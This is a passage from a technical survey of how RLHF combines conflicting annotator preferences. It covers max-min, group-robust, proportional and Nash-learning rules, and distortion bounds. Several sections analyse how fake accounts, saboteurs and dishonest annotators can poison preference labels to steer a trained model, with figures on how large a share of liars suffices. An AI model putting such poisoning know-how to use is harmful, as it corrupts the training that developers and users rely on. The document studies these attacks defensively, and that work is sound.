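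Regret here is the total squared error of the combined reports minus that of the best single worker. Hao and Duan prove that with N truthful workers, their method's regret over T rounds is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For 100 workers, this bound averages 0.14 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.05 over 10,000.

They also prove that the median report's regret can grow in proportion to T. In their example, one worker is always right, while the median report has a squared error of at least one half in every round, so its regret is at least T/2. The example requires at least half the workers to give the right answer less than a 30 percent chance in every round. The median also has linear regret in milder cases, whenever its average error exceeds the best worker's by a fixed amount, because it never gives more weight to workers who have been more accurate.

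This does not contradict the guarantee of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who use a median to approximate the average of people's preferences, where nobody is right or wrong. Hao and Duan want to find the most accurate annotator, which is possible because the true answer becomes known.

The expectation-maximisation methods described earlier have no such check, and Hao and Duan show that this also gives annotators an incentive to lie. If everyone else gives the same answer, an annotator can raise their estimated reliability by giving it too, whatever they believe. Annotators who hold a minority view would therefore gain influence by hiding it.

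Truthful weighting has a similar weakness if workers care about their share of the total weight. A worker's share also rises when others do badly, so a worker can gain by shifting a report towards the outcome that would hurt rivals most. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, use ideas from betting to design weight updates under which workers who look one round ahead still do best by reporting truthfully. Hao and Duan assume that workers care only about their own weight before the app divides it by the total.

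Hao and Duan's method did best in a test where GPT-2 learned to judge whether radio channels were busy. The method can also tolerate some mistakes in checking. If the recorded truth is wrong with probability ε, a worker's best lie differs from their real belief by at most ε, and average regret rises by at most 2ε per round.

For most preference labels, though, no sensor will ever show whether A or B was better. A developer could use their own verdict as the truth, but annotators would then earn weight by predicting the developer's opinion instead of reporting their own. The method also doesn't deter the saboteur described earlier, who earns weight with honest answers and lies only where it matters.

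## Giving each group a guaranteed say

Suppose the 35 annotators in the running example honestly prefer B. Filtering them out would then be a mistake. Following the majority might also be a mistake, because A gives these annotators nothing and gives everyone else only slightly more than B does. Several methods guard against this by treating annotators as members of groups and guaranteeing each group something.

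### The max-min rule

A pooled reward model fits small groups worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for rewards that are linear in fixed features. For a group that supplies a share η of the labels, the distance between the pooled reward's weights and the group's is at least a constant times ε(1 − η), where ε measures how much the group's choices differ from everyone else's. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so the lower bound for a group with 10 percent of the labels is nine times the bound for the other group.

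Chakraborty and colleagues propose to choose the policy that is best for whichever group does worst under it. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a number of groups and start a reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the group whose model makes that person's labels most likely.
3. Refit each model to its members' labels. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Train the policy. At every update, find the group with the lowest expected reward and move the policy towards what that group wants, with the usual penalty for straying from the original model.

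Steps 2 and 3 are a version of expectation-maximisation that places each annotator in exactly one group. They require annotator identifiers, but the developer does not need to know the groups in advance.

In the running example, A gives the minority 0 and C gives the majority 0, while B gives the minority 1 and the majority 0.8. The max-min rule therefore picks B. A policy that randomly chooses A one time in six and B otherwise does slightly better for the worst-off group, because both groups then get 0.83. This calculation doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups.

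Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with conflicting preferences. As the ratio of the larger group to the smaller rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's choices fell from 70 to 42 percent, worse than guessing. At 10:1, the policy trained on a single reward model beat the original language model in 55 percent of comparisons by the larger group's standards and 45 percent by the smaller group's. The max-min policy won 57.5 and 60 percent, respectively.

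However, the max-min policy seems to have learned from groups of equal size, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward model trained on equal groups, which scored 56 and 52 percent. On two other pairs of groups, max-min beat a single model trained this way by 0.8 to 2.9 points. With only 50 test prompts, chance could explain differences of this size. The experiment clearly shows that pooling hurts a small group, but it provides little evidence about how well max-min works when one group is small.

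### Deciding who is worst off

The max-min rule has to compare one group's rewards with another's, but preference labels don't support that comparison. Suppose we add 1 to the minority's utility for every answer. None of the minority's labels would change, but A would give both groups 1, while B would still give the majority only 0.8, so the max-min rule would switch from B to A.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge in *SharedRep-RLHF* that labels determine each group's reward only up to a constant. They fix the constant by assuming that rewards are linear in known features, so the choice of features affects which group counts as worst off.

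Comparing regrets avoids the problem. A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own ideal policy minus the reward it gets from the shared one, so any constant added to its rewards cancels. Chidambaram and colleagues choose the policy that minimises the largest regret. In the running example this gives the same mixture as max-min, because each group's favourite is worth 1 to it. If the minority cared half as much about everything, max-min would choose B every time, but min-max regret would choose A 29 percent of the time.

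Regret still depends on the units used to measure reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a group that answers more consistently gets larger fitted rewards, so saboteurs who answer consistently would seem to have a lot at stake.

Chidambaram and colleagues also estimate the groups differently, by assigning each annotator a probability of belonging to each one. They train one policy per group with DPO, weighting everyone's labels by these probabilities. To produce a single policy, they repeatedly raise the weight of the groups with the most regret and continue training.

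They tested this on 1,500 simulated users who answered survey questions according to the opinions of four countries. The largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. Mexico, which supplied 30 percent of the users, was the worst-off country under both methods, while Britain, with 15 percent, did much better. A smaller group is therefore not necessarily served worse. On a second dataset, of simulated personalities, the largest regret fell from 4.14 to 3.44.

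The method assumes that expectation-maximisation has found the right types. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that this step adds a lot of complexity and has no guarantees. Chidambaram and colleagues concede that the result depends on the starting point, and they use a simpler clustering algorithm to choose that point and reduce the risk.

### Weighting known groups by their loss

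A developer who has recorded each annotator's group does not need to discover types. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train a policy to minimise the DPO loss of the worst-off group, meaning the one with the highest loss. After each label, the algorithm raises the weight of that annotator's group by a factor that grows with the loss, then updates the policy in proportion to the new weight. When training changes only the model's last layer, the gap between the worst-off group's loss and the best achievable value shrinks at a rate of 1/√T over T steps, so halving the gap takes four times as many steps.

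On survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, the method reduced the worst group's loss and narrowed the differences between groups. It gave most of the extra weight to the two countries whose answers the model had predicted worst before this stage of training.

Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt, so the policy can give A to the majority and B to the minority. Without the group's name, the policy's output has to be a compromise between the groups. In the running example, minimising the worst group's loss then has the same effect as giving the two groups equal weight. B leads A by 0.76, compared with 0.08 in the ordinary fit, and this lead stays the same however small the minority is.

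A high loss may also mean that a group's labels are noisy. If one group answers at random, its average loss is at least 0.69, and it reaches that minimum only when the model scores both answers equally. A policy that doesn't take the group as an input would therefore minimise the worst loss by learning nothing from the labels. Careless annotators do more damage here than under ordinary training, so the developer should remove them first. Ramesh and colleagues warn that their objective may be too conservative and offer a setting that balances the worst group's loss against the average loss.

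Focusing entirely on the worst-off group can leave that group worse off than a rule that also gives the other groups some weight. *APPA* (2026) reports that policies trained on the minimum group reward often scored well on a fairness index, but their worst-off group scored lower than under a method that adapts the groups' weights. This is possible because a fairness index can be high when every group is served equally badly.

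### Small groups supply few labels

Training a separate reward model for each group prevents one group's labels from distorting another's model, but leaves each model with less data. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. It proposes two compromises, clustering similar annotators and learning a representation common to all of them.

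Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment from *MaxMin-RLHF*, in which one group wants positive reviews and the other wants short ones, and varied the minority's share. Under max-min, the two groups' scores approached parity only once the minority reached about 20 percent, which shows how serious the shortage of data can be. The method's guarantee for the worst-off group is therefore weakest when that group is small.

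The error bound for a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of labels from that group, so the 20 percent figure is not a general threshold. A 5 percent minority supplies as much information as a 20 percent minority in a dataset a quarter of the size.

SharedRep-RLHF assumes that each group's reward is a mixture of the same K traits. Everyone's labels help to estimate the traits. Each group has its own K mixing weights, which add up to one, so with two traits the developer has to learn only one number for each group. The policy still maximises the reward of the worst-off group.

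The table shows the minority's average score on two tasks. In this version of the review task, the majority wants short reviews and the minority wants mainly positive ones. In the maths task, the majority mainly wants brief solutions and the minority wants solutions that proceed through guiding questions. A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scores 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths.

| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared traits |
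|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing traits helps when the minority supplies 10 percent of the labels or less. On the maths task, separate models do better at 15 and 20 percent, perhaps because the minority then has enough labels of its own and assuming common traits only makes the models worse. The maths results are also erratic: max-min does worse with a 5 percent minority than with a 1 percent one.

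In their theory, Mukherjee and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the error bound for every group shrinks as the whole dataset grows, however few labels the group supplied. That cannot be right in general, because a group's mixing weights can be learned only from its own labels, so a group that gave a single label should not get the same guarantee as one that gave half of them. The proof, in the 2025 version of *SharedRep-RLHF*, starts from the sum of all the groups' errors and then treats the errors as if they were the same for each group. The weaker claim, that pooling helps to learn the traits themselves, is plausible and fits the results.

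Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) study the bias that pooling causes in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They simulated 60 raters in three groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted 46.9 percent of choices correctly. Separate models for three estimated clusters raised this to 67.9 percent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

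Gopinadh and colleagues had 20 raters in each of their three groups, so no group was a majority, yet they conclude that averaging lets a majority dominate. Their single model was also less accurate than random guessing, which would have treated all three groups equally. The improvement in overall accuracy is too large to be chance, but the narrower gap between groups may well be chance, since the test set held only about 80 comparisons per group. The experiment ended with the reward models, so it does not show how to combine them into one policy.

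### Influence in proportion to size

A more modest guarantee is that each group has influence in proportion to its size. Kim and colleagues treat people with the same favourite answer as a group and propose two axioms for rules that assign each answer a probability.

- **Population-proportional alignment.** The probability of a group's favourite must be at least α times the group's share of the population. The factor α can depend on the rankings but must be above zero.
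- **Population-bounded manipulability.** However the members of a group with share w misreport, the probability of their favourite cannot exceed γw + (1 − γ), for some fixed γ above zero. Only a group that includes everyone can make its favourite certain.

The second axiom limits how over-represented a group can become, but does not remove an individual's incentive to lie.

Borda fails both axioms in the running example. It always chooses B, which only 35 percent rank first, and gives the other 65 percent's favourite no chance. Maximal lotteries also fail. A maximal lottery is a random choice of answer that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other way of choosing. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so here it always picks A, which has 65 percent support, and gives B no chance. With two answers, either rule can switch from always choosing one to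 always choosing the other when support moves from 49 to 51 percent.

Random dictatorship, which draws an annotator at random and picks that person's favourite answer, satisfies both axioms with α and γ equal to 1. But it requires knowing what share of annotators rank each answer first, which pairwise data don't always reveal. Kim and colleagues prove that with n answers, no rule based on pairwise shares can guarantee an α above 2/n for every population. With ten answers, such a rule can guarantee a group at most a fifth of its proportional share.

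Their own rule gives each answer a probability proportional to u, the lowest share of annotators who prefer it to any one rival. This u is an upper bound on the answer's share of first choices. In the running example, the bounds equal the true shares of first choices (0.65, 0.35 and 0), so the rule matches random dictatorship. In general, each group's favourite gets at least the group's share divided by the sum of the bounds, which the developer can calculate from the data.

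A group with share w can never push its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, and the limit is often much lower. In the running example, the limit for B's supporters is 35 percent, which they already have. Under Borda, they can make B win by falsely ranking A last instead of second. Under this method, that lie has no effect, because A's lowest pairwise share is 0.65 either way.

A developer who wants to stay closer to the majority can make each answer's probability proportional to u × e^(su). At s = 0, this is the proportional rule. As s grows, the policy concentrates on the answer with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the running example, the probability of A is 65 percent at s = 0, 89 percent at s = 5 and 97 percent at s = 10. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both satisfy the first axiom and always choose a Condorcet winner, so the developer has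 to compromise between the two.

In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional rule's choices beat a randomly chosen film 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for ordinary RLHF and 77 percent for a maximal lottery. But every group's favourite got at least 49 percent of its proportional share under the proportional rule, whereas the other two rules gave some groups nothing. When one group misreported its preferences, its favourite's probability rose by an average of 6.1 points under RLHF, 1.2 under the maximal lottery and 0.09 under the new rule with s = 1.

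The benefit was less clear when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on general instructions. When groups differed in expertise, the worst-represented group got 14 percent of its proportional share under the new rule and 13 percent under DPO. When groups differed in preferred style, the figures were 50 and 38 percent. They used GPT-4.1 to decide which group each response suited, which added noise.

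The proportional rule uses only first choices, so it ignores that the majority likes B almost as much as A. As a result, the minority gets an average utility of only 0.35, compared with 0.83 under max-min. The rule also has to give some probability to whatever a group ranks first. If 5 percent of annotators favour a dangerous answer, the policy will sometimes produce it, so the developer must exclude such answers beforehand.

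### When the small group is fake

The main objection to max-min is that it protects a group of five people as strongly as a group of 35. The table shows how often each rule chooses A over B in the running example as the minority shrinks.

| Rule | Chance of A, 35 dissenters | Chance of A, 5 dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% |
| Borda | 0% | 100% |
| Max-min, one fixed answer | 0% | 0% |
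| Max-min, random choice allowed | 17% | 17% |
| Proportional rule | 65% | 95% |

Max-min is defensible if the five annotators are honest, since A is worthless to them and the others lose little, but if the five are fake accounts, it has let them overrule 95 people.

Attackers can do more damage by inventing a preference. Suppose that, alongside the two honest groups, a few false accounts claim to value C at 1 and both A and B at 0. If the developer treats these accounts as a third group, the best max-min policy chooses C 47 percent of the time, although every honest annotator prefers B to C. The utility of the worst-off honest group falls from 0.83 to 0.47. Methods that discover groups from the labels are especially vulnerable, because the false accounts only have to agree with one another to look like a group.

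One safeguard against attackers is to protect only groups whose membership the developer can verify, such as by region or first language. If the developer fixes these groups before collecting labels, a block of accounts with unusual answers does not become a new group. Attackers could still pose as members of a real group, and the smallest groups are the easiest to take over. Six false accounts would outnumber the genuine members of a group of five but would hardly affect a group of 65, so identity checks need to be strictest for the smallest groups. This approach also leaves out minorities who share a taste but no recorded trait.

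The other reply is to limit a group's influence according to its share of the population. If the accounts that favour C make up 5 percent of the pool, the proportional rule chooses C about 5 percent of the time. The trade-off setting that Ramesh and colleagues suggest can also limit a group's influence. Suppose the developer maximises a score that gives 90 percent of the weight to average utility and 10 percent to the utility of the worst-off group. In the running example, five dissenters can't prevent A from winning, but 35 can still secure B.

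A limit based on population share also needs verification, because it counts accounts. An attacker who adds a thousand false accounts to a hundred real annotators controls about 91 percent of the pool, and the proportional rule would give the attacker's favourite about the same share of the probability.

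## How much average welfare comparisons can secure

A developer may care less about each group's share of influence than about average utility, which measures how well the policy serves people overall. Comparisons cannot always show which answer has the highest average utility, but they can rule out the worst choices. Researchers have recently calculated how much average utility a rule can guarantee using only comparisons.

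### What hesitation reveals

The 65 annotators in the running example always choose A over B, whether they value B at 0.8 or at 0.1. Real annotators choose less consistently when two answers seem about equally good, so how often they choose each answer gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. Suppose each annotator has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Here β measures how reliably choices follow utility, not the strength of training as before. At β = 4.6, an annotator chooses an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 99 percent of the time.

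If the majority values B at 0.8, its members now choose A only 72 percent of the time, while the minority chooses B 99 percent of the time. A gets 47 percent of the labels, so B wins. If the majority values B at 0.1, A gets 64 percent of the labels and wins. In both cases the winner has the higher average utility.

The labels still overcount weak preferences, because the logistic curve flattens. At β = 4.6, a utility gap of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better answer 11 percentage points above one half. A gap ten times as large raises it only 49 points above one half.

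Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss by distortion. They divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility a rule achieves, and take the worst case over all populations. A rule with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best average utility. In the running example, if the minority is honest, B gives an average utility of 0.87 and A gives 0.65, so a rule that picks A has a ratio of 0.87/0.65, or 1.34.

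With perfectly firm labels, this ratio has no upper limit. The 65 might value A at 0.01 and the other answers at almost nothing, while the 35 value B at 1. B's average utility would then be about 54 times A's, and a smaller value for A would make the ratio larger. Gölz and colleagues note that with firm choices, Borda and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner have infinite distortion.

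### A limit on every rule

Hesitation makes the worst case finite, but some loss remains. Suppose there are a hundred answers and β is 4.6. A minority of 18.7 percent values one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority chooses the special answer 99 percent of the time and the majority chooses the other answer 61 percent of the time. These choices cancel, so every pair splits 50–50.

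If each annotator gives one comparison, the labels are distributed like fair coin tosses no matter which answer is special, so no rule can do better than guessing. The special answer has an average utility of 0.187 and the others 0.081, so a wrong guess loses more than half of the achievable average utility.

As the majority's preference weakens and the number of answers grows, the ratio between the best average utility and what a rule can achieve rises towards

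(β/2)(e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule with one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion lower than this, which is about β/2 for large β.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion | Share of the best average utility guaranteed | Upper bound on Borda's distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% | 1.17 |
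| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.35 | 43% | 5.51 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% | 25.0 |

The guarantee weakens as choices become more reliable, because people who hesitate less reveal less about how much they care.

With two comparisons from each person, a rule could look for people who choose the same answer both times, and under the assumptions described earlier this can identify the whole distribution of preferences. But most familiar rules would not benefit. Gölz and colleagues adjust the shares slightly so that the special answer, which a minority badly wants, narrowly loses to every rival. Any rule that gives such an answer at most 1/m of the probability, where m is the number of answers, has at least the same distortion, and this includes Borda.

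Distortion also depends on what counts as zero utility. If every utility in the running example were 1 higher, the ratio between B and A would fall from 1.34 to 1.13, even though nobody's preferences would have changed. The model also gives everyone the same β, so someone who answers carefully looks like someone who cares a lot.

### A game between policies

The maximal lotteries mentioned earlier achieve the lowest possible distortion. Imagine a zero-sum game in which two players each choose a policy, each policy produces an answer, and a randomly chosen annotator picks the winner. A maximal lottery is a policy that at least breaks even on average against any other policy. Such a policy exists because the game is zero-sum and both players have the same options.

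When majorities form a cycle, so that there is no Condorcet winner, the lottery chooses randomly among the answers. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 55 to 45, the lottery picks A 57 percent of the time, B 14 percent and C 29 percent.

Unlike Borda, maximal lotteries are also unaffected by exact copies of an answer. In the running example with firm labels, ten copies of C would lower the minority that B needs to win under Borda from just above one third to just above one twelfth, because every annotator prefers B to each copy. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-duplicates, and that these can change even a maximal lottery.

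Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the same idea to language models. The developer uses a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, then trains the policy against earlier versions of itself. Training usually includes a penalty for straying from the reference policy. The method can represent preference cycles because it doesn't give each answer a single score.

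The proof that this achieves the limit rests on one inequality. Let u and v be one person's utilities for two answers. Then

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(Lu − ℓv), where L = ¼ and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

The left side is the probability of choosing the first answer minus one half. Its slope is βL when the utilities are equal, and its average slope is βℓ as the gap grows from 0 to 1. The curve flattens over that range, so ℓ is smaller than L. The left side is at most βL(u − v) if u is larger than v, and at most βℓ(u − v) if v is larger. Both bounds are at most β(Lu − ℓv).

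The right side is linear, so averaging it over everyone gives an expression in average utilities. Let π be the maximal lottery and π* the policy with the highest average utility. Since π wins at least half its contests against π*, the average of the left side is at least zero. It follows that

L × (average utility of π) ≥ ℓ × (average utility of π*).

The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the formula above.

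The corresponding proof for Borda, and so for RLHF without a penalty, uses the inequality twice. A Borda winner does well against an average rival, so the proof must also bound how good that rival is. Using the inequality twice squares the factor, as the last column of the table shows. Gölz and colleagues also prove that Borda's distortion is at least about β for large β, which is twice the lowest possible distortion. They apply both bounds to public leaderboards, which fit the same model to people's votes.

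These results assume honest annotators, but a short extension covers dishonest ones. If a share ε of annotators answer arbitrarily on every pair, a lottery that wins half its contests overall wins at least (½ − ε)/(1 − ε) of them among honest annotators. This lowers the honest annotators' guaranteed average utility by at most 2ε/((1 − ε)β). At β = 4.6, the loss is at most about 0.05 if 10 percent of annotators are dishonest and 0.23 if 35 percent are.

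An attack is easier when honest annotators sometimes choose the option they value less. Suppose everyone values A at 1 and B at 0.8. Honest annotators choose A 72 percent of the time, so liars who always choose B need only about 30 percent of the pool to make B win. If honest annotators always chose A, the liars would need half the pool.

### Staying close to a reference policy

The penalty for diverging from the reference policy affects Nash learning and RLHF differently. Nash learning keeps the same bound when compared with the best policy that diverges no further. For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which distortion grows exponentially with β.

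One example has three answers, X, Y and Z, with β = 4.6. A majority of 96 percent values Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0. The other 4 percent value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Z appears in the comparison data 200 times as often as X or Y, but the reference policy almost never produces Z.

X beats Z 4.6 percent of the time, and Y beats Z 4.9 percent of the time. Nearly all the comparisons involve Z, so the fitted reward ranks Y above X, although X beats Y directly by 70 to 30. The penalty keeps Z rare but doesn't restrict the choice between X and Y, so RLHF selects Y. Average utility is then about 0.04 instead of 0.21. Nash learning selects X because it compares the policies that training can reach.

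The example depends on a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the reference policy gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. They study RLHF that caps extreme rewards before training the policy. In a representative case, this method's distortion grows roughly as β times the logarithm of the mismatch. With no mismatch, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

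This result makes ordinary RLHF look much safer, provided the developer draws the two answers in each comparison independently from the model that training starts from. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited when some pairings are deliberately made more common, and warn that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard oversamples new and highly ranked models.

### The same guarantee for every listed group

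A policy can win half its contests in the whole population and still lose nearly all of them within one group, so the inequality does not guarantee that group any welfare. In the running example with firm labels, the maximal lottery always picks A, which is worth nothing to the 35.

A system that recognises who is asking can give different people different answers. If the groups do not overlap, the developer can run Nash learning separately for each. The 65 then get A, the 35 get B, and average utility is 1, compared with 0.87 when everyone gets B. Overlapping groups are harder because someone who belongs to several groups can receive only one answer. With ten groups, learning a separate policy for every combination could require 1,024 policies, many of them learned from very few labels.

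Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, solve this problem with Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). For one prompt with a fixed list of answers, it works as follows:

1. Give each listed group a weight and its own lottery over the answers.
2. When an annotator arrives, mix the lotteries of all the groups that person belongs to, giving more influence to those with higher weights.
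3. Draw one answer from the mixture and another at random from the rest, and ask which is better.
4. Shift the lotteries of that person's groups towards the winner and away from the loser. Raise a group's weight if its lottery did better than the mixture.
5. After training, serve each person the average of the mixtures that their groups would have received in each round.

No fixed lottery then beats the policy within any group by more than a sampling error. The inequality therefore applies to each group separately, and the distortion bound in the table holds for every group, measured against that group's own best lottery.

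The bound improves if the members of a group agree. If they share a favourite answer that the policy is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1 as the number of labels grows. At β = 4.6, if a group's best lottery falls 0.05 short of giving all its members their individual favourites, GLHF loses at most about 0.07 more, apart from sampling error. So the developer should choose groups whose membership predicts what people like.

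The number of comparisons needed grows in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population, but only logarithmically with the number of groups. With four answers, six groups, β = 4.6 and a moderate limit on straying from the reference policy, the proven requirement for bringing the sampling loss for a 10 percent group below 0.1 is about 375,000 comparisons on a single prompt. A 1 percent group would require about ten times as many.

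The method needed far less data in practice. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and simulated one comparison per person. Their six overlapping groups included one of all participants, one of people aged 45 or over, one of women, and one of people who work from home. They trained on 90% of the data and measured utility on the rest. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under Nash learning.

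Serving the coffees at random scored 1.12, so much of GLHF's advantage comes from avoiding the harm that a single learned policy did to some groups. The simulated drinkers always chose the coffee they had rated higher, and the theoretical bound is infinite in that setting. The result was similar when they sometimes chose the lower-rated coffee (β = 4), at 1.09 against 1.27. The researchers chose some of the groups because their tastes differed from the population's, and they did not test GLHF against other methods that use group membership.

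GLHF requires the developer to list the groups in advance and to know each person's memberships during training and use. An assistant with user accounts may have this information, but a public leaderboard that publishes one ranking cannot use it. The developer should also list "everyone" as a group. Otherwise, a policy could serve people in the overlap between groups well and everyone else badly, and the population's distortion could exceed that of every listed group.

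Fake groups do less damage here than under the max-min rule. If false accounts that favour C form a separate group, GLHF gives C to those accounts and doesn't change the answers other people get. Attackers who pose as members of a real group can still worsen the answers that group gets.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

The distortion bounds assume that the policy can give any probability to any answer. A reward model that scores all answers from the same features has less freedom, and may fail the much weaker requirement that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should score higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that a fitted linear reward can violate this requirement under the logistic loss and a wide range of other convex losses.

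The proof uses six answers with two features each. The table gives numbers for a population split 65 to 35 between majority and minority. The majority's utility is the first feature plus three times the second, while the minority simply dislikes the first feature.

| Answer | Features | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.83 |
| P2 | 1.9, 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.79 |
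| Q1 | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.46 |
| Q2 | 0.9, 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.42 |
| R1 | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.03 |
| R2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers R1 to R2, but the pooled fit scores R2 higher. The majority likes R1 because it has more of the second feature, and the minority likes it because it has less of the first. The fit gives the first feature a weight of 0.37 and the second only 0.09, so it matches neither group's reasons. This could not happen if each answer had its own free score, because the fit would then follow the Borda order. Halpern and colleagues report that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) extends the failure to richer kinds of reward model.

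Fitting the reward to majority labels would put R1 above R2 here, since some weights reproduce the majority's whole ranking. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* also proves that any linear rule using only which option each majority prefers must reverse a unanimous preference in some other case.

The same paper offers a rule that avoids the failure. The rule considers only rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the answers that at least one of these rankings puts first, it picks the one that beats the most other answers by majority vote. It then fills each later place in the same way. The rule runs efficiently as a series of small linear programs.

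A suitable ranking always exists, because every annotator's own ranking respects all the unanimous preferences. With real labels, however, a single misclick can break unanimity. A developer could instead protect preferences that 95 percent of annotators share, but perhaps no single annotator holds all of them, and then there may be no linear reward that satisfies them all.

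## What robustness costs when the minority is honest

A rule that guards against a dishonest minority does harm when the minority is honest, but protecting an honest minority also makes it possible for dishonest annotators to benefit. The table shows which answer each of the main rules chooses in the running example when 5, 20 or 35 of the hundred annotators rank B over C over A. The last two rows give the answer with the higher average utility, followed by the averages for that answer and its rival.

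| | 5 dissenters | 20 dissenters | 35 dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | A | A | A |
| Reliability weighting | A | A | A |
| Borda | A | A | B |
| Max-min over known groups, one fixed answer | B | B | B |
| Right answer if the minority is honest | A (0.95, 0.81) | B (0.84, 0.80) | B (0.87, 0.65) |
| Right answer if the minority is malicious | A (1, 0.8) | A (1, 0.8) | A (1, 0.8) |

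With 5 dissenters, A is right whether or not they are honest. With 20 or 35, B is right if they are honest and A is right if they are lying. The labels are the same either way, so a rule that uses only labels must be wrong in one of the two cases at each of these sizes, and can be right in at most four of the six cases overall. Pairwise majority and reliability weighting are right in four, and go wrong when 20 or 35 dissenters are honest. Borda is also right in four, but goes wrong when 20 are honest and when 35 are lying. Max-min is right in only two, because it chooses B even with 5 dissenters.

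The mistakes differ in size. Choosing A against 20 honest dissenters lowers average utility by only 0.04, while choosing B for 20 liars lowers it by 0.2. Suppose the developer thinks the minority is honest with probability q, and let m be its share. Choosing B instead of A changes average utility by 1.2m − 0.2 if the minority is honest and by −0.2 if it is lying. The expected change is positive when

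q > 1/(6m).

With 35 dissenters, B is better if the chance that they are honest is above 48 percent. With 20, that chance must be above 83 percent. If the minority is smaller than one sixth, A is better even if the developer is certain that the minority is honest. These thresholds depend on the assumed utilities.

A developer who cannot estimate q could choose at random. With 35 dissenters, a policy that gives A 48 percent of the time loses about 0.10 on average under either reading, about half the loss from always making the wrong choice.

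### Overruling a majority and erasing a minority

A rule can deny the majority the answer it wanted or leave the minority with no effect on the result, and average utility combines these two losses. With 35 honest dissenters, the majority loses 13 units of utility in total if the rule chooses B, and the minority loses 35 if it chooses A. With 5 dissenters, the totals are 19 and 5 respectively.

In this example, pairwise majority never overrules the majority but erases the minority at every size. Max-min never erases the minority but overrules the majority at every size. Borda erases a minority of 5 or 20 and overrules the majority when the minority is 35. The proportional rule described earlier causes some of each loss. With 35 dissenters, each member of the majority loses 0.07 on average and each dissenter loses 0.65. The developer can trade one loss for the other by changing the rule's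 setting s.

Overruling the majority does not always help a minority. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that rules limiting each annotator's influence may have to overrule close majorities. Strategyproof rules can, in the worst case, leave nearly everyone with almost no benefit. A developer who uses a rule that follows the majority less closely should therefore check who, if anyone, benefits.

If the question has a right answer, overruling a mistaken majority is no loss. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) uses this argument to defend weighting raters unequally on Community Notes, the system in which X users rate notes that add context to posts. The paper treats rating notes as gathering information, where weighting people by their accuracy is normal, rather than as voting.

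The paper also considers whether such weights reward quality or only conformity. Its model attributes part of each rating to ideology and weights raters by how well the remaining part tracks a note's helpfulness. Disagreeing for ideological reasons therefore shouldn't lower a rater's weight, and an expert who spots a flaw that others miss should gain weight once later raters agree.

This protects minorities whose disagreement follows the ideological divide in the model. If the 35 differ in some other way, the model will treat their dissent as a sign of low quality. They also can't expect later ratings to prove them right, because when the difference is one of taste, there is no fact for the others to discover.

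### The price of using a median

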